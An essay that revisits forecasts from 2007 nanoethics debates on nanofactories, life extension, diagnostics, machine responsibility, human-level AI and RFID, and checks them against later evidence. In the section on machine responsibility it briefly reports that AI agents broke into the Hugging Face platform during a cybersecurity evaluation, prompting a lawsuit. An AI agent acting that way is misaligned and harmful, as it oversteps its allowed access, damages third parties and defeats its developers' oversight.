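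Nobody has built a nanofactory. In *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, Richard Jones calls Drexler's vision "largely unrealised", although the inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected it to be fully realised by about 2025. Some enthusiasts blame a conservative scientific establishment in the United States. Jones replies that disputes there did not constrain other countries, and that if the technology were easy, somebody in China would probably have developed it by now. He thinks Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties and may have learned the wrong lesson from biology. Living cells do contain molecular machines, but these work in warm water, where molecules jostle and stick to each other, and they look nothing like miniature factory equipment.

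Laboratory work has made some progress. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. Working at 4 degrees above absolute zero, they removed hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, then brought the site towards a molecule carrying a carbon pair, in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, until the pair moved across. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They drew an X with 18 atoms and joined new pairs to ones already in place. The last step in building a pattern of two four-atom chains succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

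Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that these and related experiments support Drexler against the chemist Richard Smalley, who had said that mechanical tools could not control reactions so precisely. The site promotes cryonics, whose customers would need molecular repair, so it has a reason to be hopeful. Its claim is still fair, and it acknowledges that the experiments have not produced an assembler.

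The technology is still very far from a working factory. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a structure that needs 100 steps would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts, unless somebody corrected the errors along the way. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single tool placing one pair a second would take some 800 trillion years to assemble it. A factory would therefore need vast numbers of tools working at once.

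According to Soft Machines, Nordmann had asked for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. A committee of the US National Research Council considered the question in 2006. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates such systems would reach, and recommended experiments. That still looks like the right answer, and experiments were an inexpensive way to take the possibility seriously without redesigning the economy.

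### Longer lives

In 2006, Madeleine Bunting's "most conservative" scenario was that life expectancy would reach 110 within thirty years. Ten of those years remain, and life expectancy for women in Japan, among the highest in the world, was about 87 in 2024.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, average length of life in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born there in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper's six forecasting methods instead give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years for people born between 1939 and 2000, and no group born in those years is forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few of them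 now die that their survival can improve only slightly.

To check whether the methods were too pessimistic, Andrade and colleagues applied five of them to people born between 1919 and 1938, most of whose deaths were on record. Some underestimated average lifespan by up to 2.4 years, but this was not enough to explain the whole slowdown. Past predictions also give reason for caution. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that twentieth-century experts repeatedly proposed upper limits to longevity that people later passed. In the 1960s, many thought the gains were nearly exhausted, just before deaths from heart disease began to fall.

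Forecasts like these extend past trends, so they count against anyone who expects ordinary medical progress to lead to 110. They are much weaker evidence against Aubrey de Grey, who was counting on a new kind of treatment. One such treatment has now reached patients. In April 2026 an ophthalmologist injected ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). ER-100 is meant to return old cells to a more youthful state. By October three people had received it, and Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision.

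This result is exciting, but three patients are too few to establish that the treatment works, and improving eyesight is different from extending life. Jeanne Calment still holds the record for the longest life. She died in 1997 aged 122, according to National Geographic.

Philosophers still discuss the question in the conditional form that Nordmann accepted. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes John Harris's argument, similar to de Grey's, that a duty to save lives is also a duty to extend them indefinitely. It then reports a survey of 198 British people about imaginary populations. Given a choice between 2 million people living to 100 and 64 million living to 75, 69 per cent chose the smaller population. Once lifespans reached about 150 years, people began to prefer larger populations to still longer lives. The answers are some evidence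 of what people value now, and no government needs to act on them.

### Diagnoses without cures

Much of the prediction about diagnosis came true. By the genome institute's figures, the cost of reading a human genome fell from several million dollars in 2007 to about $500 in 2022. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration let 23andMe tell customers about their genetic risk of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease without a doctor. In May 2025 the agency cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's, for people aged 55 and over who already have symptoms.

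Nordmann had objected to taking nanomedicine's diagnostic powers for granted, and the company Theranos later illustrated the risk of doing so. It promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, collected in a tube it called a "nanotainer". Investors put in hundreds of millions of dollars, but the technology did not work, and in 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding them. An ethicist who had written about the burden of knowing too much from a Theranos test would have missed the actual problem, which was that customers were getting unreliable results.

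The other half of the prediction, that there would be no treatment, is also becoming less accurate. Since 2023 American doctors have been able to prescribe lecanemab, which slowed decline in people with early Alzheimer's by 27 per cent over 18 months in its main trial. The benefit is modest and the drug can cause bleeding in the brain, but some patients who are diagnosed can now choose whether to take it.

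### Who answers for a machine?

According to Nordmann, the futurologist Ian Pearson "and many others" proposed holding machines criminally responsible. Legislators have not adopted the idea. The European Parliament came closest in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. This request concerned compensation, not punishment, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

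Courts and prosecutors have continued to look for a person or a company to hold responsible. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission.

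AI agents have made the question more pressing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI, the agents' developer, in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

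Machines did come to act more and more on their own, as the first half of the if-and-then statement supposed, but the second half did not follow. Legislators had other ways to respond, such as making developers liable, and anyone who had prepared only for the trial of a robot would have overlooked these options.

### Human-level AI

Bostrom's claim has held up best. In 2007 Nordmann wrote that human-level AI "remains incredible", but it no longer is. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

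AI is still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. The median answer among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047. Both answers assumed that AI would reach this level this century.

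Bostrom asked people to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. Experts' median estimate for a demanding version of it is now about that year. He was right that the possibility deserved consideration, although his passage gave no reason to expect human-level AI by then.

### The present that was overshadowed

Nordmann wanted ethicists to look instead at "less spectacular, more familiar technologies". One was radio-frequency identification (RFID) and the "smart environments" that engineers were building with it. RFID uses small tags that let a scanner recognise an object without touching it. The other was new materials. He thought hardly any technical development of the twentieth century had mattered more than materials such as plastics.

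Nordmann was right that tracking would matter, but the smartphone became a more important tracking device than the RFID tag. An ethicist who had followed his advice and studied RFID would have asked useful questions about the wrong device. Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, ten weeks after his paper appeared online, and smartphones soon recorded their owners' movements far more thoroughly than tags in shops could. In 2018 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man whose phone company had given investigators 12,898 location points covering 127 days, and ruled that the police generally need a warrant for such records.

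Nordmann made a less successful forecast in a footnote about data gloves, which turn hand movements into commands. He expected manufacturers to refine them and adapt them to commercial uses long before anyone could consider getting a useful brain implant. Healthy people still do not buy brain implants, but few own data gloves either.

Plastics, which Nordmann used as an example from the past, have become a larger problem since 2007, but no nanomaterial has yet had comparable effects. The OECD's *Global Plastics Outlook* (2022) found that yearly plastic production doubled between 2000 and 2019 to 460 million tonnes, and that only 9 per cent of plastic waste was recycled. In *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in Atheromas and Cardiovascular Events*, Marfella and colleagues (2024) followed 257 patients after surgery on a neck artery. Those with plastic particles in the removed deposits were about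 4.5 times as likely as the others to have a heart attack or stroke or to die over the next three years, though the study cannot establish that the particles were the cause.

Manufactured nanoparticles have caused more argument than proven harm. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority could not rule out that titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, damages DNA. The European Union banned it from food the next year, but Britain did not. The largest effect of nanoparticles so far has been beneficial. Soft Machines explains that research on carrying cancer drugs to tumours led to the particles that deliver messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech Covid-19 vaccines. Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, writes that the label "nanotechnology" faded while the useful parts of the field became tools, materials, processes and standards.

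Nordmann's complaint that speculative concerns overshadow present ones fits at least one case. In 2008 Treder was pleased that the public had put the dangers of nanofactories in "proper perspective" against "less critical worries" such as nanoparticle toxicity. But the priorities of Treder's campaign group do not show that anyone else neglected nanoparticle toxicity, and the experiments on distraction give little reason to assume that they did.

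### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) is one of the few studies that have scored old technology forecasts. It assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half arrived in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but those in the other fields did much worse.

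Many of the graphs that annoyed Nordmann came from Kurzweil. Soft Machines reports that Nordmann wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth. Volunteers eventually did part of this work for Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). They marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 and judged more than half to be strongly wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) partly blames universities for the state of such forecasting, because scholars in the humanities and social sciences long ignored debates about long-term technological change. Enthusiasts therefore developed their own methods, some of which involve drawing trends from the Big Bang onwards. Ignoring incredible futures thus has its own drawback, because bad forecasts go unchallenged.

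Forecasters can also be too cautious. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of the cost of energy technologies with the actual figures for 2019, and found that experts and statistical models had both underestimated progress in almost every case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

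Extra information does not always improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical forecasts of technological advances between 2005 and 2023, with 2,393 predictions from each model. One model used four measures of how each capability had advanced in the past. When the researchers added twenty indicators about products, the forecasts became less accurate in most years, and advances that the model gave a high probability happened less often than it predicted.

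These results support Nordmann's distrust of dated predictions, but not a rule that stranger forecasts are less likely to come true. An ethicist who discounted nanofactories and human-level AI equally in 2007 would have taken nanofactories too seriously or human-level AI not seriously enough.

### Reading the score

There are only six examples, including the brain interface, and a critic chose them because they sounded far-fetched, so counting how many came true would not show who was right. Suppose somebody in 2007 had given each a 10 per cent chance of coming true within twenty years. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would come true was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. A person could therefore reasonably doubt each of the six and still have a nearly even chance of being wrong about at least one.

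The deadlines also differ. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology predicted that molecular manufacturing would "almost certainly" arrive by 2020, which was a mistake if those words meant a probability of about 95 per cent. But in Nordmann's version of the example, it would arrive within 20 to 50 years, a period that only begins in 2027. The prediction of indefinite life extension has no deadline, so no passing date can prove it wrong.

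The outcome also does not show whether somebody reasoned well. A person who expected powerful AI because they believed all technology grows exponentially would have been right for a bad reason, since the same reasoning would have led them to expect nanofactories. The National Research Council was sensible to recommend a few experiments on molecular manufacturing, even though no factory followed. In hindsight, it is easy to remember the case that supports one's own view, which is AI for enthusiasts and nanofactories for sceptics.

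### Did early ethical work keep its value?

In 1994 patients' organisations and neurologists published guidelines on predictive testing for Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disease. They recommended counselling before and after the test, and insisted that nobody should be pressed to take it. Most people at risk have chosen not to be tested. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green and colleagues (2009) told adults whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and gave them education and counselling. These adults showed no significant rise in anxiety or depression compared with people who were not told. But customers who buy a test and read the result alone at home do not get that education or counselling.

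Work on machine responsibility has lasted too. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and it may then be unfair to hold them responsible. California's case against OpenAI depends on whether the developer could have foreseen what its agents did, which is a closely related question. Matthias could raise the issue without knowing what an AI agent would look like.

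Early work on RFID tags was useful even though phones overtook them. In 2009 the European Commission recommended that organisations assess how RFID would affect privacy before using it. Since 2018 European law has required a similar assessment for any high-risk use of personal data, whatever device collects it.

Detailed plans for particular devices have aged worse, as did the genome project's rules for testing in clinics. Treder was proud of a scheme to distribute personal nanofactories widely with technical restrictions built in, but nobody has built a nanofactory. We shouldn't conclude much from a handful of cases, because people remember early work that proved useful and forget the rest. To find out how much of it kept its value, somebody would have to take every nanoethics paper from a single year, such as 2007, and trace which ones a court, regulator or laboratory later used.
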